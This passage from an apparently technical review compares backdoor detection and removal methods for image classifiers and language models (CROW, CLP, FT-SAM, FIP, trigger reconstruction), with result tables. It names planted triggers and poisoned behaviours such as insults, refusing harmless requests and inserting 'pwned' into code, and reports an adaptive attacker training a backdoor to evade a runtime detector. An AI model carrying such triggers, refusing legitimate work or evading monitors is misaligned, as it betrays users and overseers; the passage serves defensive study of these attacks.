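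They also tested four defences against BadNets and against Blended, an attack that mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. The loss surfaces became sharper overall, especially under two of the defences, while the other two left the surface for clean images flat. Most defences in the benchmark work well against BadNets, so a repair seems able to succeed without flattening the loss surface. Flattening may still help, but these results weaken any argument that sharpness makes a backdoor persist.

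Wu and colleagues caution that, in their own measurements, the Hessian on poisoned data "makes no sense" for defended models. Before the repair, the weights are near a minimum of the loss on poisoned images with the attacker's labels, but afterward they are on a slope. Suppose that loss is now 10 + 5w + 0.5w² and the model is at w = 0. Moving the weight by 0.1 changes the loss by about 0.5, yet the second derivative is only 1, the same as in the flat example above. Sharpness can therefore be low where the loss is changing quickly, so comparing it on poisoned data before and after a repair gives only weak evidence of whether the repair made the model smoother.

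### Layer-to-layer change as a warning sign

Min, Pham and Sun, who wrote the CROW paper with one other researcher, have since built a detector that measures layer-to-layer change while a model is in use. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method, which uses the last token of the prompt before the model starts its answer. For every layer, the detector subtracts that token's representation from the next layer's to get a step. It compares each step, number by number, with those from 200 clean prompts and combines the deviations from all layers into one score. If the score is too high, the system withholds the model's answer.

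The tests covered 56 backdoors in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. On average, the detector missed between 0.7% and 4.2% of triggered prompts, depending on the model, and wrongly blocked 12.5% to 15.7% of clean prompts. These averages leave out two backdoors that also affected the models' behaviour on clean prompts. For those two, the scores of clean and triggered prompts nearly overlapped, and the detector missed about 77% of triggered prompts. Including them raises the average share of triggered prompts missed from 4.2% to 9.4% for Llama-3-8B and from 1.3% to 6.8% for Qwen2.5-14B.

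The next table shows how well a single layer's score separated triggered prompts from clean ones, measured by the mean AUC in each third of the network. The last column counts the backdoors that were easiest to detect at a layer in the first third.

| Model | First third | Middle third | Last third | Best layer in first third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 | 0.807 | 0.821 | 3 of 14 |
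| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.605 | 0.794 | 0.892 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.518 | 0.827 | 0.955 | 0 of 14 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.580 | 0.722 | 0.872 | 0 of 14 |

The newer detector's signal is strongest in the middle and late layers, whereas the disruption in CROW's diagnostic appeared in early-to-middle ones. The studies used different models and measures, so these results do not directly contradict each other. The difference may also come from which tokens were measured. CROW's consistency measure averages over all tokens, including the trigger's, while the newer detector uses only the last token, which the trigger can affect only through attention. A disturbance could begin at the trigger in early layers and reach the last token in later ones. The early-to-middle pattern comes from one attack on Llama-2-7B and is not a general description of where backdoors act.

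A step of ordinary length can also get a high score, because the detector divides each component's deviation by how much that component normally varies. A tiny change in a direction that is usually constant therefore counts heavily. Suppose clean prompts produce steps that average (1, 0), with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.01. A triggered step of (1, 0.05) is only about 0.1% longer, but its second component is five standard deviations from the average. According to Min and colleagues, the most revealing changes occur in these low-variance directions. A consistency loss depends on the angle between whole vectors, so such a change would barely affect it, and training on that loss would do almost nothing to remove the change. On Llama-3, the detector's score separated triggered from clean prompts better than 15 other candidate signals, including cosine similarity.

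Other unusual prompts raise the score even when a model has no backdoor. The detector flagged 92% to 100% of prompts that used DAN, a role-play template for getting around a model's safety training. It also flagged every prompt injection with a text instruction hidden in an email or a coding question. Catching these prompts is useful, but it shows that the signal is not specific to backdoors. Calibration on general instructions does not carry over to emails or code, which suggests that harmless prompts from an unfamiliar domain can also look abnormal.

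Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, use sensitivity to noise as a warning sign in decentralized federated learning, where participants train models on their own data and exchange updates directly with their neighbours. Defending participants probe their neighbours' models with private random inputs and compute three scores, one of which is a randomized-smoothing version of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Pan and Tang reason that an attacker can train a model to pass a known, fixed test but will find it harder to prepare for secret random probes. The system combines the scores before deciding which neighbours to trust, so the noise test's contribution can't be determined from overall performance. Random probes are also unlikely to contain the trigger, and Grosse and colleagues found low W around inputs that do.

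### From a warning sign to a repair

A signal that accompanies a backdoor is enough to detect it, but repairing the model by reducing that signal works only if doing so also stops the behaviour. If the trigger affects the output through the disruption between layers, penalising that disruption should weaken the backdoor. If the disruption is only a by-product, training could remove it and leave the backdoor in place.

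Min and colleagues tested their detector against an attacker who knows about it and trains a backdoor into Llama-3 while penalising high detector scores on triggered prompts. For an attack whose trigger is a phrase at the start of the instruction, 76.5% of triggered prompts got past the detector with the strongest penalty, compared with none without a penalty. For two other attacks, 16.5% and 4.0% got past with the strongest penalty. The first backdoor evidently did not need the abnormal steps that the detector looks for. The signal was harder to remove from the other two, which is consistent with a closer connection between the signal and the backdoor behaviour. These results don't apply directly to CROW, because the penalty targeted the detector's score rather than CROW's consistency loss.

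A defender can't tell from a correlation whether to raise or lower W. Backdoors that work well have a low W, so a defender who took low W to be the cause of their success would try to make predictions less stable around triggered inputs, which is the opposite of smoothing. In the step-and-plateau example, a repair has to make the model give the right answer at x = 2, however steep or stable the function is there.

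Changing the signal deliberately would provide better evidence. Researchers could fine-tune copies of the same backdoored model on the same clean data, with and without a smoothing penalty, and then measure the signal and the ASR on triggered inputs. The copies would need the same amount of training and the same loss of clean performance, since a penalty that damages the whole model can also lower the ASR. If copies with a similar remaining signal had similar ASRs regardless of how the signal was reduced, that would favour the view that the signal is part of the mechanism.

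## Removal experiments on image classifiers

In the papers that introduced them, repairs of this kind for image classifiers lower the average ASR from at least 90% to below 4% and reduce accuracy by at most about four points. Smoothing's contribution to this success is less clear. Two papers, from 2023 and 2024, compare fine-tuning with and without a term that flattens the loss surface. The term accounts for 36 points of the fall in ASR in one paper and only three in the other. An older method prunes parts of the network that look too sensitive. A 2025 method estimates the trigger's effect inside the network and trains the model to withstand it.

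### Finding the channels that respond to a trigger

An image network computes in channels. Each channel slides one small filter over its input and records how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each position. Zheng and colleagues measure a trigger's effect on a channel by the trigger-activated change (TAC),

TAC_k = (1/n) Σ_x ‖F_k(x) − F_k(δ(x))‖,

where x runs over n test images, F_k(x) is the output of channel k and δ(x) is the same image with the trigger added. If the trigger moves a channel's output from 0.2 to 3.2 on one image and from 0.5 to 1.5 on another, its TAC is 2.

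Computing the TAC requires the trigger, so a defender needs a substitute. Zheng and colleagues reason that a channel detecting a small trigger must react strongly to a small change in the image, and should therefore have a high Lipschitz constant. Their evidence is a scatter plot for one attack, a BadNets backdoor in a ResNet-18 (a standard 18-layer network). The few channels with an extremely high TAC mostly had an unusually high upper bound on their Lipschitz constant as well.

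The bound comes from the weights alone. For a channel in layer l with weights w_k, it is

‖w_k‖ · σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) ⋯ σ(W_{l−1}),

where σ(W) is the spectral norm of an earlier layer's weight matrix. Suppose two earlier layers have norms of 2 and 1.5. A channel with weights (3, 4), which have length 5, then has a bound of 15, and one with weights (0.6, 0.8) has a bound of 3. All channels in a layer share the factor of 3 from the earlier layers, so comparing them requires only their own weights.

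Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP), the method of Zheng and colleagues, uses this shortcut. It works in four steps:

- Merge each convolution with the batch normalisation that follows it, a step that rescales the channel's output.
- Reshape each channel's filter into a small matrix and take its spectral norm, which approximates the exact value at much lower cost.
- Compute the mean μ and standard deviation s of these norms within each layer.
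- Set a channel's weights to zero if its norm exceeds μ + u·s, where u is the only setting to choose.

In practice, CLP removes channels with unusually large weights, but weight size is an imperfect guide to what a channel does. In a ReLU network, one can make a channel's norm ten times as large without changing the network's output for any image, by multiplying the channel's weights and bias by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights on that channel by 10.

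Pruning a channel cannot raise the Lipschitz constant of its own layer, but it can make the outputs of later layers more sensitive to the input. If two channels both output 10x and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero, but removing one channel leaves 10x or −10x. CLP therefore smooths representations in the sense that it lowers an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, but measurement is needed to tell whether the whole network becomes smoother.

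### How many channels the threshold can catch

The pruning rule has a limit that follows from simple arithmetic, which is not in the CLP paper. Suppose a fraction p of a layer's channels has one high norm a, and the rest has one low norm b. The mean is b + p(a − b), and the standard deviation is (a − b)√(p(1 − p)). The high channels therefore lie

(1 − p)(a − b) / [(a − b)√(p(1 − p))] = √((1 − p)/p)

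standard deviations above the mean. With u = 3, the rule prunes them only if this exceeds 3, which requires p to be below one tenth.

The size of the gap between high and low norms doesn't affect which channels the rule prunes, because raising the high norms also raises the mean and the standard deviation. In a layer of 64 channels, six with a norm of 10 and 58 with a norm of 1 give a threshold of 9.7, so the rule prunes all six. With seven channels at 10 and 57 at 1, the threshold rises to 10.4 and the rule prunes none.

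By Cantelli's inequality, at most 1/(1 + u²) of any set of values can lie u or more standard deviations above its mean. CLP can therefore remove at most a tenth of a layer's channels with u = 3, and at most one in 26 with u = 5. This limit protects clean performance, but it makes the method depend on the backdoor occupying few channels in each layer. The rule can also prune healthy channels. If the norms in a clean layer of 512 channels followed a normal distribution, an average of about 0.7 channels would exceed the u = 3 threshold by chance.

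### Pruning results

Zheng and colleagues tested CLP against seven attacks on ResNet-18 networks, using both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. On CIFAR-10, with u = 3, the average ASR fell from 98.7% to 2.8% and accuracy from 94.0% to 93.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, with u = 5, the average ASR fell from 97.5% to 1.9% and accuracy from 63.4% to 62.4%. Clean fine-tuning on 1% of the training images left average ASRs of 36.1% on CIFAR-10 and 55.9% on Tiny ImageNet. CLP used no images and took 2.9 seconds on an ordinary processor.

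Input-Aware, an attack that generates a different trigger for each image, had the highest remaining ASRs, at 9.9% and 8.7%. These are still large reductions, and CLP achieved them without any knowledge of the trigger.

The setting u needs to be chosen more carefully than the averages suggest, because its safe range differed between attacks and architectures. As u decreased, the ASR usually collapsed well before accuracy did. Near zero, however, the ASR of some networks rose back to 100%, because almost every channel was gone and the predictions no longer made sense. The best value for a VGG-16 network was about 9, which did not work for other architectures, although values from 3 to 4 were generally adequate. A defender with no data can't measure ASR or accuracy and has to rely on the default.

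### Fine-tuning against the worst nearby weights

*Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) begins by showing that clean fine-tuning can leave a backdoor largely intact. Fine-tuning a network with a Blended backdoor on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images for 100 epochs (passes through the data) lowered the attack success rate (ASR) only from 97.7% to 82.2%. The network already fitted those images well, so the gradients were tiny and the weights hardly changed.

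Their method, FT-SAM, replaces the ordinary loss L(w) with the worst loss in a neighbourhood of the weights:

min_w max_ε L(w + ε), subject to ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ.

Here ε is a change to the weights w, ρ limits its size, and T is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values. Each training step first uses the gradient g to approximate the ε that increases the loss most, as ρT²g/‖Tg‖. It then computes the gradient at w + ε and uses it to update w. In a narrow valley of the loss, a small change to the weights can raise the loss sharply, so this training favours wide valleys.

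The matrix T makes the disturbance larger for larger weights. For example, if weights of 2 and 0.5 both have a gradient of 0.1 and ρ is 0.1, the first weight changes by 0.194 and the second by 0.012, a ratio of 16 to 1. Zhu and colleagues chose this form because neurons with large weights tended to have a high TAC. Their plots show this relationship for ten attacks, which supports CLP's premise more broadly than the original plot did.

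On CIFAR-10, with ten attacks, FT-SAM lowered the average ASR from 95.7% to 2.5%, while clean fine-tuning lowered it to 38.8%. Accuracy was 92.1% after FT-SAM and 91.8% after clean fine-tuning. This comparison is close to a fair test of the flattening term, since both methods used the same images, number of epochs and learning rate and ended with nearly equal accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, with eight attacks, FT-SAM lowered the ASR from 89.6% to 1.2%, while clean fine-tuning lowered it to 41.8%. However, FT-SAM also reduced accuracy from 56.4% to 52.2%, 3.6 points below clean fine-tuning, so general damage to the network may explain some of the difference in ASR.

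Zhu and colleagues attribute FT-SAM's removal of the backdoor to smaller weights. After FT-SAM the weight norms were lower, and the neurons with the largest norms had changed most. FT-SAM's success therefore doesn't establish that flatness removed the backdoor. Smaller weights also lower the upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant, unless a following normalisation step scales the output back up, so FT-SAM may work for much the same reason as CLP. Fine-tuning with a direct penalty on large weights, but without the search for nearby weights that raise the loss, would help separate the two explanations.

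In the same paper, pruning neurons before applying FT-SAM unexpectedly raised the final ASR for three attacks. The combination was a version of fine-pruning, which removes the neurons that are least active on clean images and then fine-tunes the rest. Using FT-SAM for the second stage left an ASR of 33.8% for a clean-label attack, which poisons images without changing their labels, compared with 3.5% for FT-SAM alone. Pruning first also raised the ASR from 3.8% to 17.4% for LF and from 2.8% to 14.7% for SSBA.

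### Penalising curvature

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, made flatness the explicit aim. They argue that a backdoored network has to fit clean and poisoned data at once and therefore settles in a sharper minimum. Their method, FIP, minimises

L(θ) + η_F Tr(F) + (η_r/2) Σ_i F̄_ii (θ_i − θ̄_i)².

The first term is the loss on clean images. The second is the smoothing term, where Tr(F), the trace of the Fisher information matrix F, is the average squared length of the gradient of the log-probability. The third term keeps the weights θ near their starting values θ̄. It restricts a weight more strongly the more important that weight is according to F̄, the Fisher matrix of the original network on clean images. The constants η_F and η_r set the strength of the last two terms.

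Karim and colleagues would have preferred to penalise the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, but computing it at every step takes too much computation. They instead penalise the Hessian's trace, which they approximate by Tr(F). The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so if none is negative, it is at least as large as the largest one. For example, eigenvalues of 5, 1 and 0.1 give a trace of 6.1. This bound can fail when an eigenvalue is negative, as with 5 and −4, which give a trace of 1. The substitution is therefore reasonable near a minimum, but not in general.

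The version used for most of the paper's results trains far fewer numbers. It writes each weight matrix as fixed directions and a stretch factor, or singular value, for each direction, and adjusts only the stretch factors. For one convolutional layer in the paper's example, this means training 256 stretch factors instead of 819,200 weights. The largest stretch factor is the layer's spectral norm, so this version directly adjusts the quantities that bound the Lipschitz constant. However, its penalty concerns the loss surface, and the objective doesn't require the largest stretch factors to shrink.

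The tests covered four image datasets. On CIFAR-10, across 14 attacks, FIP cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from 99.3% to 3.5% and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, FIP lowered the ASR by 95.4 points and accuracy by 2.4, while FT-SAM lowered them by 94.8 and 4.2. FIP's clearest advantage there was its smaller loss of accuracy on clean images. Its CIFAR-10 repairs took 20.8 seconds on average, roughly a fifth of FT-SAM's time.

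The Hessian measurements fit the hypothesis. Before repair, the largest eigenvalue was between 514 and 718 for eight attacks on CIFAR-10. For BadNets, it fell from 573.8 to 2.8 after FIP, while the ASR fell from 100% to 1.9%. But Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which masks neurons and has no flatness penalty, lowered the same eigenvalue to 8.4 and the ASR to 6.9%, so flattening may accompany successful repairs without causing them. BackdoorBench also found that the loss surface became sharper under some defences.

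The paper's theoretical argument does not settle the matter either. It uses Lipschitz constants, but they describe how the loss gradient varies with the weights. The argument shows only that the backdoored model has a larger upper bound on its curvature.

In a more informative experiment, Karim and colleagues dropped only the smoothing term. The average ASR over eight attacks was 4.6%, compared with 1.5% for the full method and 99.7% before repair. Fine-tuning the stretch factors on clean images, with the weights held near their old values, therefore achieved about 97% of the full method's reduction without smoothing. Dropping the third term instead lowered accuracy by about 2.7 points and barely changed the ASR.

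A repaired network can also have a low ASR and still misclassify many triggered images. Karim and colleagues measured how often repaired networks assigned triggered images to their true class. For BadNets, the figure was 86.8% with FIP and 84.7% with clean fine-tuning. For SIG, which overlays a wave pattern on the image, FIP reduced the ASR to 0.9%, but only 55.2% of triggered images were classified correctly, compared with 53.4% for clean fine-tuning. FIP's advantage over clean fine-tuning was about two percentage points for both attacks.

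These figures conflict with those of Zhu and colleagues on how well clean fine-tuning works. For the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues report an ASR of 88.0% after fine-tuning on 1% of the training images. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the FIP researchers, reports 4.8% for the same kind of network, with the same learning rate, the same number of epochs and about the same amount of data. If clean fine-tuning already works this well, a flattening term can't add much. The backdoors may differ in strength, and only a comparison on identical backdoored networks could show which baseline is typical.

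### Why a flatter loss need not mean smoother representations

NGF, a 2023 method, can make the loss smoother without changing the hidden representations. It retrains only the final classifier layer, using the inverse of the Fisher matrix to adjust the direction of each update. The earlier layers keep their weights, so a triggered image still produces the same hidden representation, but the final layer classifies it differently. For BadNets, Karim and colleagues report that NGF reduced the largest Hessian eigenvalue from 573.8 to 2.8 and the attack success rate from 100% to 1.9%, whereas ordinary gradient descent on the same layer left them at 556.1 and 98.3%.

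For four attacks, the eigenvalue, trace and ASR reported for NGF are identical to those in the 2024 paper for FIP. The two methods train different parameters with different objectives, so twelve exact matches are hard to explain as separate measurements. The point about representations follows from NGF's design and does not depend on these figures, but the size of the flattening needs an independent check.

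Flattening the loss can even make a representation less smooth. For example, suppose a network with two weights turns an input x into a hidden value ax and then into the output abx. (This example is not from any of the papers.) Its only training example has input 1 and correct output 1, so the loss is 0.5(ab − 1)². At any minimum, ab = 1 and the largest Hessian eigenvalue is a² + b², which is 100.01 when a = 0.1 and b = 10 but only 2 when a = b = 1. Moving from the first solution to the second makes the loss about 50 times flatter and leaves every output unchanged, but it raises the Lipschitz constant of the hidden value from 0.1 to 1.

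A defender also measures flatness on clean images. In the extreme case where a neuron is inactive on all of them, changing its outgoing weights does not affect the loss, so the loss surface is perfectly flat in those directions, whatever the neuron does when a trigger appears. When Zhu and colleagues pruned the neurons least active on clean images and did nothing else, the ASR stayed between 79% and 100% for all eight attacks they tried. Those backdoors evidently did not depend on inactive neurons alone, which may be one reason why fine-tuning on clean images can affect them.

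### Reconstructing the trigger's effect

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki et al., 2025) argues that earlier methods often pick the wrong neurons. It compares the neurons that several defences select with those that have the highest TAC in the last layer before the classifier, and often finds little overlap. Weight size can therefore correlate with TAC in general, as CLP assumes, but still be a poor way to identify the few neurons that matter most.

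Their alternative is to estimate the trigger's whole effect on that layer. For each class k, they compute the shortest vector s that moves all clean images into class k when added to their hidden representations h_i:

minimise ½‖s‖², subject to (w_k − w_j) · (h_i + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j,

where w_k and w_j are the classifier's weights for the two classes. Suppose there are only two classes, w_k − w_j is (3, 4), and class j leads by 10 points on the image that is hardest to move. The shortest sufficient vector is then (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2 and adds exactly 10 points to class k.

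Backdoor training tends to bring the target class's boundary closer to the clean images, so the vector for that class should be unusually short. On CIFAR-10, its length was 2.35 to 2.92 standard deviations below the mean across classes, and the rule flags any class more than 2 below. In a network without a backdoor, the shortest vector was only 1.48 below. The target class's vector also closely matched the real TAC, which the researchers could compute because they knew the trigger.

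The arithmetic of CLP's threshold also applies here. One outlier among ten classes can lie at most three standard deviations from the mean. If two of the ten classes were targets with equally short vectors, and the other eight had longer vectors of equal length, both targets would lie exactly two standard deviations below the mean, and the rule would miss them. Iwahana and colleagues leave the case of several target classes for future work.

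The repair then fine-tunes the network on two losses. The first penalizes misclassifying clean images, and the second penalizes misclassification after adding the target's vector s to each hidden representation. In the earlier step-and-plateau example, the second loss would correct the output on the plateau itself. It requires stability only in one estimated direction and over one estimated distance, which is a much narrower requirement than a low Lipschitz constant.

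Iwahana and colleagues tested their method and eight others against six attacks, using 5% of the training images. GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs, and SAU is a defence that fine-tunes on deliberately perturbed images. Each cell gives the average accuracy, then the average ASR, in per cent.

| Dataset and network | No defence | CLP | FT-SAM | SAU | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
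| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.7 / 99.7 | 75.7 / 29.3 | 92.9 / 2.0 | 90.0 / 1.1 | 92.2 / 2.4 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.2 / 99.0 | 80.8 / 52.0 | 94.6 / 34.1 | 92.9 / 0.1 | 93.9 / 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 92.2 / 99.5 | 50.4 / 9.8 | 90.3 / 6.5 | 88.2 / 2.6 | 89.4 / 1.7 |

The new method's advantage is consistency, but other methods did better in some tests. FT-SAM did slightly better on both measures for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, and SAU had a lower ASR on GTSRB with a small loss of accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, reconstruction lowered the ASR from 99.8% to 0.4%, but accuracy fell from 62.2% to 58.9%. The new method's weakest result among these tests was against BadNets on CIFAR-10, where the ASR was still 10.9%.

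CLP did far worse than in its own paper. One CIFAR-10 network, with a backdoor that warps images slightly, ended up with 10.2% accuracy and an ASR of 100%, which is what a network would score if it put every image in the target class. Without that case, CLP's average on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 would be 88.8% accuracy and an ASR of 15.2%. FT-SAM's results on GTSRB also varied widely by backdoor. It nearly eliminated three of the backdoors but left BadNets with an ASR of 100%, whereas the FIP paper reports 2.8% for FT-SAM against BadNets on the same dataset.

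Iwahana and colleagues also used their estimate to choose neurons for pruning. On CIFAR-10, pruning alone left an average ASR of 46.0%, and pruning followed by clean fine-tuning left 47.9%, compared with 2.4% for their own fine-tuning. A good estimate of which neurons respond to the trigger was therefore not enough to remove the backdoor by pruning, at least in the last layer and at the share they pruned. Identifying the target class mattered less, since drawing the vector at random from all classes during training still gave an average ASR of 4.7% on CIFAR-10, although accuracy was 1.6 points lower.

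## Removal experiments on language models

Min and colleagues used CROW to repair 32 backdoored language models, with 100 trusted examples for each, and brought the attack success rate below 5% in 28 of them. Clean fine-tuning on the same examples often left the backdoor working. However, the repaired models gave less helpful answers than models given only clean fine-tuning. Min and colleagues also set the strength of the smoothing according to the backdoor's behaviour, which a defender would not know. A related method for smaller text classifiers keeps internal values within their normal ranges while the model runs. It works well against inserted trigger words but less well against triggers based on writing style or sentence structure.

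### CROW's training loop

CROW is a short round of fine-tuning on clean instructions and answers. It repeats these steps for each small batch:

- Convert the tokens to embeddings, run the model and keep the hidden representations from every layer.
- Compute the consistency loss, the cosine-based penalty on changes between consecutive layers.
- Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the embeddings, and shift every number in every embedding by ε = 0.1 in the direction that raises the loss.
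- Run the model again from the shifted embeddings and compute the consistency loss of this second pass, L_adv.
- Update the weights to reduce L_LM + α L_adv, where L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting the clean text from the original embeddings.

The shift uses only the sign of the gradient. If an embedding begins (0.05, 0.01) and the gradient there is (0.3, −0.002), the shifted embedding begins (0.15, −0.09), even though the loss depends far more on the first number than on the second.

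The constant α sets the strength of the smoothing. Min and colleagues used 5.5 for most backdoors and 11 for those that make the model refuse requests. If L_LM is 1.2 and L_adv is 0.1, the smoothing term adds 0.55 to the total loss when α is 5.5 and 1.1 when α is 11, which is almost as much as the language-modelling loss.

The shift is meant to stand in for an unknown trigger. It makes the layers as inconsistent as possible without aiming at any particular output, so the defender doesn't need to know which output the attacker wants. But the second pass has no language-modelling loss, so CROW never directly trains the model to give the right answer from disturbed embeddings. It relies on the idea, discussed earlier, that a model with more consistent layers will no longer respond to a trigger.

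As written, the loss formula also leaves out the step from the embeddings to the first layer. Min and colleagues mention in an appendix that the gap between triggered and clean inputs is largest at that step.

### The size of the perturbation

An embedding in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers. Changing each by 0.1 moves the embedding by 0.1 × √4096 = 6.4. Min and colleagues call ε small, but they don't report how long the embeddings are. If a typical number in an embedding has a size of 0.1, the perturbation is as long as the embedding, and if the typical size is 0.01, the perturbation is ten times as long as the embedding.

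Other researchers set the perturbation's size relative to the embeddings. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) limits each token's perturbation to 5% of the average embedding length for Llama-2-7B, and *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses 5% to 10% for the much smaller GPT-2. A shift of 6.4 would be 5% of the average only if the embeddings had an average length of 128, with a typical number of about 2. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) limits the change to each number, as CROW does, and found that a limit of 0.0001, a thousandth of CROW's, worked best for classifying questions from bank customers. The methods have different aims and use different models, so these comparisons don't show that 0.1 is wrong, but they make it doubtful that CROW's perturbation is small.

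An experiment on CodeLlama-7B, a model for writing code, supports the same conclusion. Raising ε from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered the model's helpfulness score only from 3.95 to 3.89, and the ASR was zero at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Min and colleagues conclude that CROW is not sensitive to ε. One possible reason is that a shift of 0.1 is already much larger than the embeddings. The first layer normalises the vectors it reads, so making such a large shift ten times larger would barely change the normalised input. In that case, the second pass trains the model on something close to random input, and the theory about small disturbances would explain little of CROW's success. Measuring the embeddings in the public Llama-2 weights would show whether the shift is that large.

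### Models, attacks and data

The attacks on chat models come from *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences for language models. They differ mainly in the trigger:

- BadNets inserts the word "BadMagic" at a random position.
- VPI puts "Discussing OpenAI" at the start of the instruction.
- Sleeper puts "Current year: 2024" at the start.
- MTBA uses one of these three triggers, chosen at random for each instruction.
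- CTBA inserts all three into the same instruction at different positions.

Min and colleagues tested five attacks on three chat models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B). They tested each attack with the two behaviours from their diagnostic, insults (called sentiment steering) and refusals of harmless requests (targeted refusal), which gave 30 backdoored models. A sixth attack makes two sizes of CodeLlama add a line that prints "pwned" to the Python programs they write.

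The researchers planted the backdoors with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. CROW also uses LoRA. It makes five passes over 100 clean examples and takes 2.2 to 3.8 minutes on one A100 data-centre graphics processor.

This test is easy in some ways. The clean examples come from Alpaca, the same instruction set the attacker poisoned, whereas a real defender would probably have to use different data. The "Sleeper" backdoor is also only a fixed phrase planted by light fine-tuning. It is named after *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues of deceptive models whose backdoors persist through safety training, but removing it is no evidence that CROW would remove the backdoors in that study.

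Min and colleagues put the share of poisoned data at just under 1%, but this is uncertain. Their ASRs before repair match those in *BackdoorLLM* for all 30 chat models, except that two values are swapped, so both papers probably used the same models. But *BackdoorLLM* describes a sample of 500 training instructions from Alpaca for these behaviours. If the training set was that small, the poisoned share was far above 1%, and the backdoors may not be typical of an attack that hides a few examples in a large dataset.

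### Results

The table gives averages over the five attacks for the chat models and single results for the code models. Each cell contains the ASR in per cent, then the score on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated the first answer to each question for helpfulness from 0 to 10.

| Model and behaviour | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
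| Llama-2-7B, steering | 33.2 / 2.51 | 10.2 / 5.27 | 0.5 / 3.77 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 84.1 or 92.1 / 4.39 | 66.4 / 4.61 | 4.7 / 4.19 |
| Llama-2-13B, steering | 57.2 / 2.65 | 30.3 / 5.48 | 2.1 / 4.59 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 90.1 / 4.99 | 63.0 / 4.79 | 7.0 / 4.56 |
| Mistral-7B, steering | 53.3 / 3.41 | 42.5 / 5.30 | 1.8 / 3.93 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | 85.3 / 5.18 | 78.4 / 5.11 | 1.7 / 4.54 |
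| CodeLlama-7B, code | 63.4 / 3.00 | 3.1 / 4.76 | 0.9 / 3.95 |
| CodeLlama-13B, code | 73.0 / 3.18 | 9.9 / 4.83 | 3.0 / 4.53 |

The reductions in attack success rate are large. With the BadNets trigger and sentiment steering, for example, the rate on Llama-2-7B fell from 65% to 0.53%, compared with 21.7% after clean fine-tuning.

Min and colleagues say CROW consistently reduces the attack success rate to below 5%, but their results include four exceptions: 25% for the composite trigger (CTBA) with refusal on Llama-2-13B, 19.6% for BadNets with refusal on Llama-2-7B, 7.5% for MTBA with refusal on Llama-2-13B, and 7.2% for CTBA with steering on Mistral-7B. The paper's text gives 2.38% for CTBA on the 13B model, but the results table lists this as the refusal figure for the 7B model.

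The sources are inconsistent about the average attack success rate before repair for refusal on Llama-2-7B, which could be 92.09% or 84.09%. Min and colleagues report an average of 92.09% across all five attacks, but that would require a rate of about 94.9% for the Sleeper attack, and they report 54.91%. *BackdoorLLM* prints the 54.91% figure twice, once with an average of 92.09% and once with 84.09%, and only the lower average is consistent with it. The attack success rate after CROW was 0.56%, so the repair was successful whichever figure is right.

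Some of the backdoors hardly worked even before any attempt to remove them. The Sleeper attack with steering had an ASR of only 5.1% on Llama-2-7B, and clean fine-tuning lowered it to zero. The 25 backdoors that started with an ASR above 50% are a better test. Clean fine-tuning left 16 of them above 50%, while CROW left none above 25%. This is strong evidence that CROW has an effect that clean fine-tuning lacks, at least with the settings used.

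Small differences between low rates mean much less. The code attack used 164 programming tasks, but CROW's exact ASR on CodeLlama-7B, 0.87%, doesn't match any whole number of successes out of 164. If each task counts at most once, the only fraction that rounds to 0.87% is one success in 115, and the only one that rounds to clean fine-tuning's 3.07% is five in 163. If so, CROW's advantage on this model is only four answers, and the scoring left out 49 of the repaired model's answers. If those answers were unusable, the repair damaged the model's coding more than its MT-Bench score suggests.

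### What smoothing adds to fine-tuning

Clean fine-tuning can look weak because of its settings. For the five refusal backdoors on Llama-2-7B, it left an average ASR of 66.4% in the tests of Min and colleagues but 38.0% in those of *BackdoorLLM*. Min and colleagues gave it the same 100 examples as CROW, but they don't specify its learning rate or the number of passes over the examples. The two papers differ even more on CleanGen, a defence that compares the backdoored model's next-token probabilities with those of a second model during generation. Min and colleagues report ASRs between 11% and 67% on these backdoors, while *BackdoorLLM* reports an average of 0.09%.

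A more informative comparison comes from their experiment with a version of CROW that has no perturbation. It applies the consistency loss directly to the clean examples. The next table averages the results for BadNets, CTBA and VPI on Llama-2-7B, again with the ASR first and MT-Bench second. (The averages are calculated here from the individual results.)

| Treatment | Steering | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
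| No defence | 47.4 / 2.87 | 91.9 / 4.37 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 15.9 / 5.27 | 73.9 / 4.60 |
| Consistency loss, no perturbation | 1.8 / 4.19 | 27.0 / 4.28 |
| CROW | 0.9 / 3.76 | 7.5 / 4.23 |

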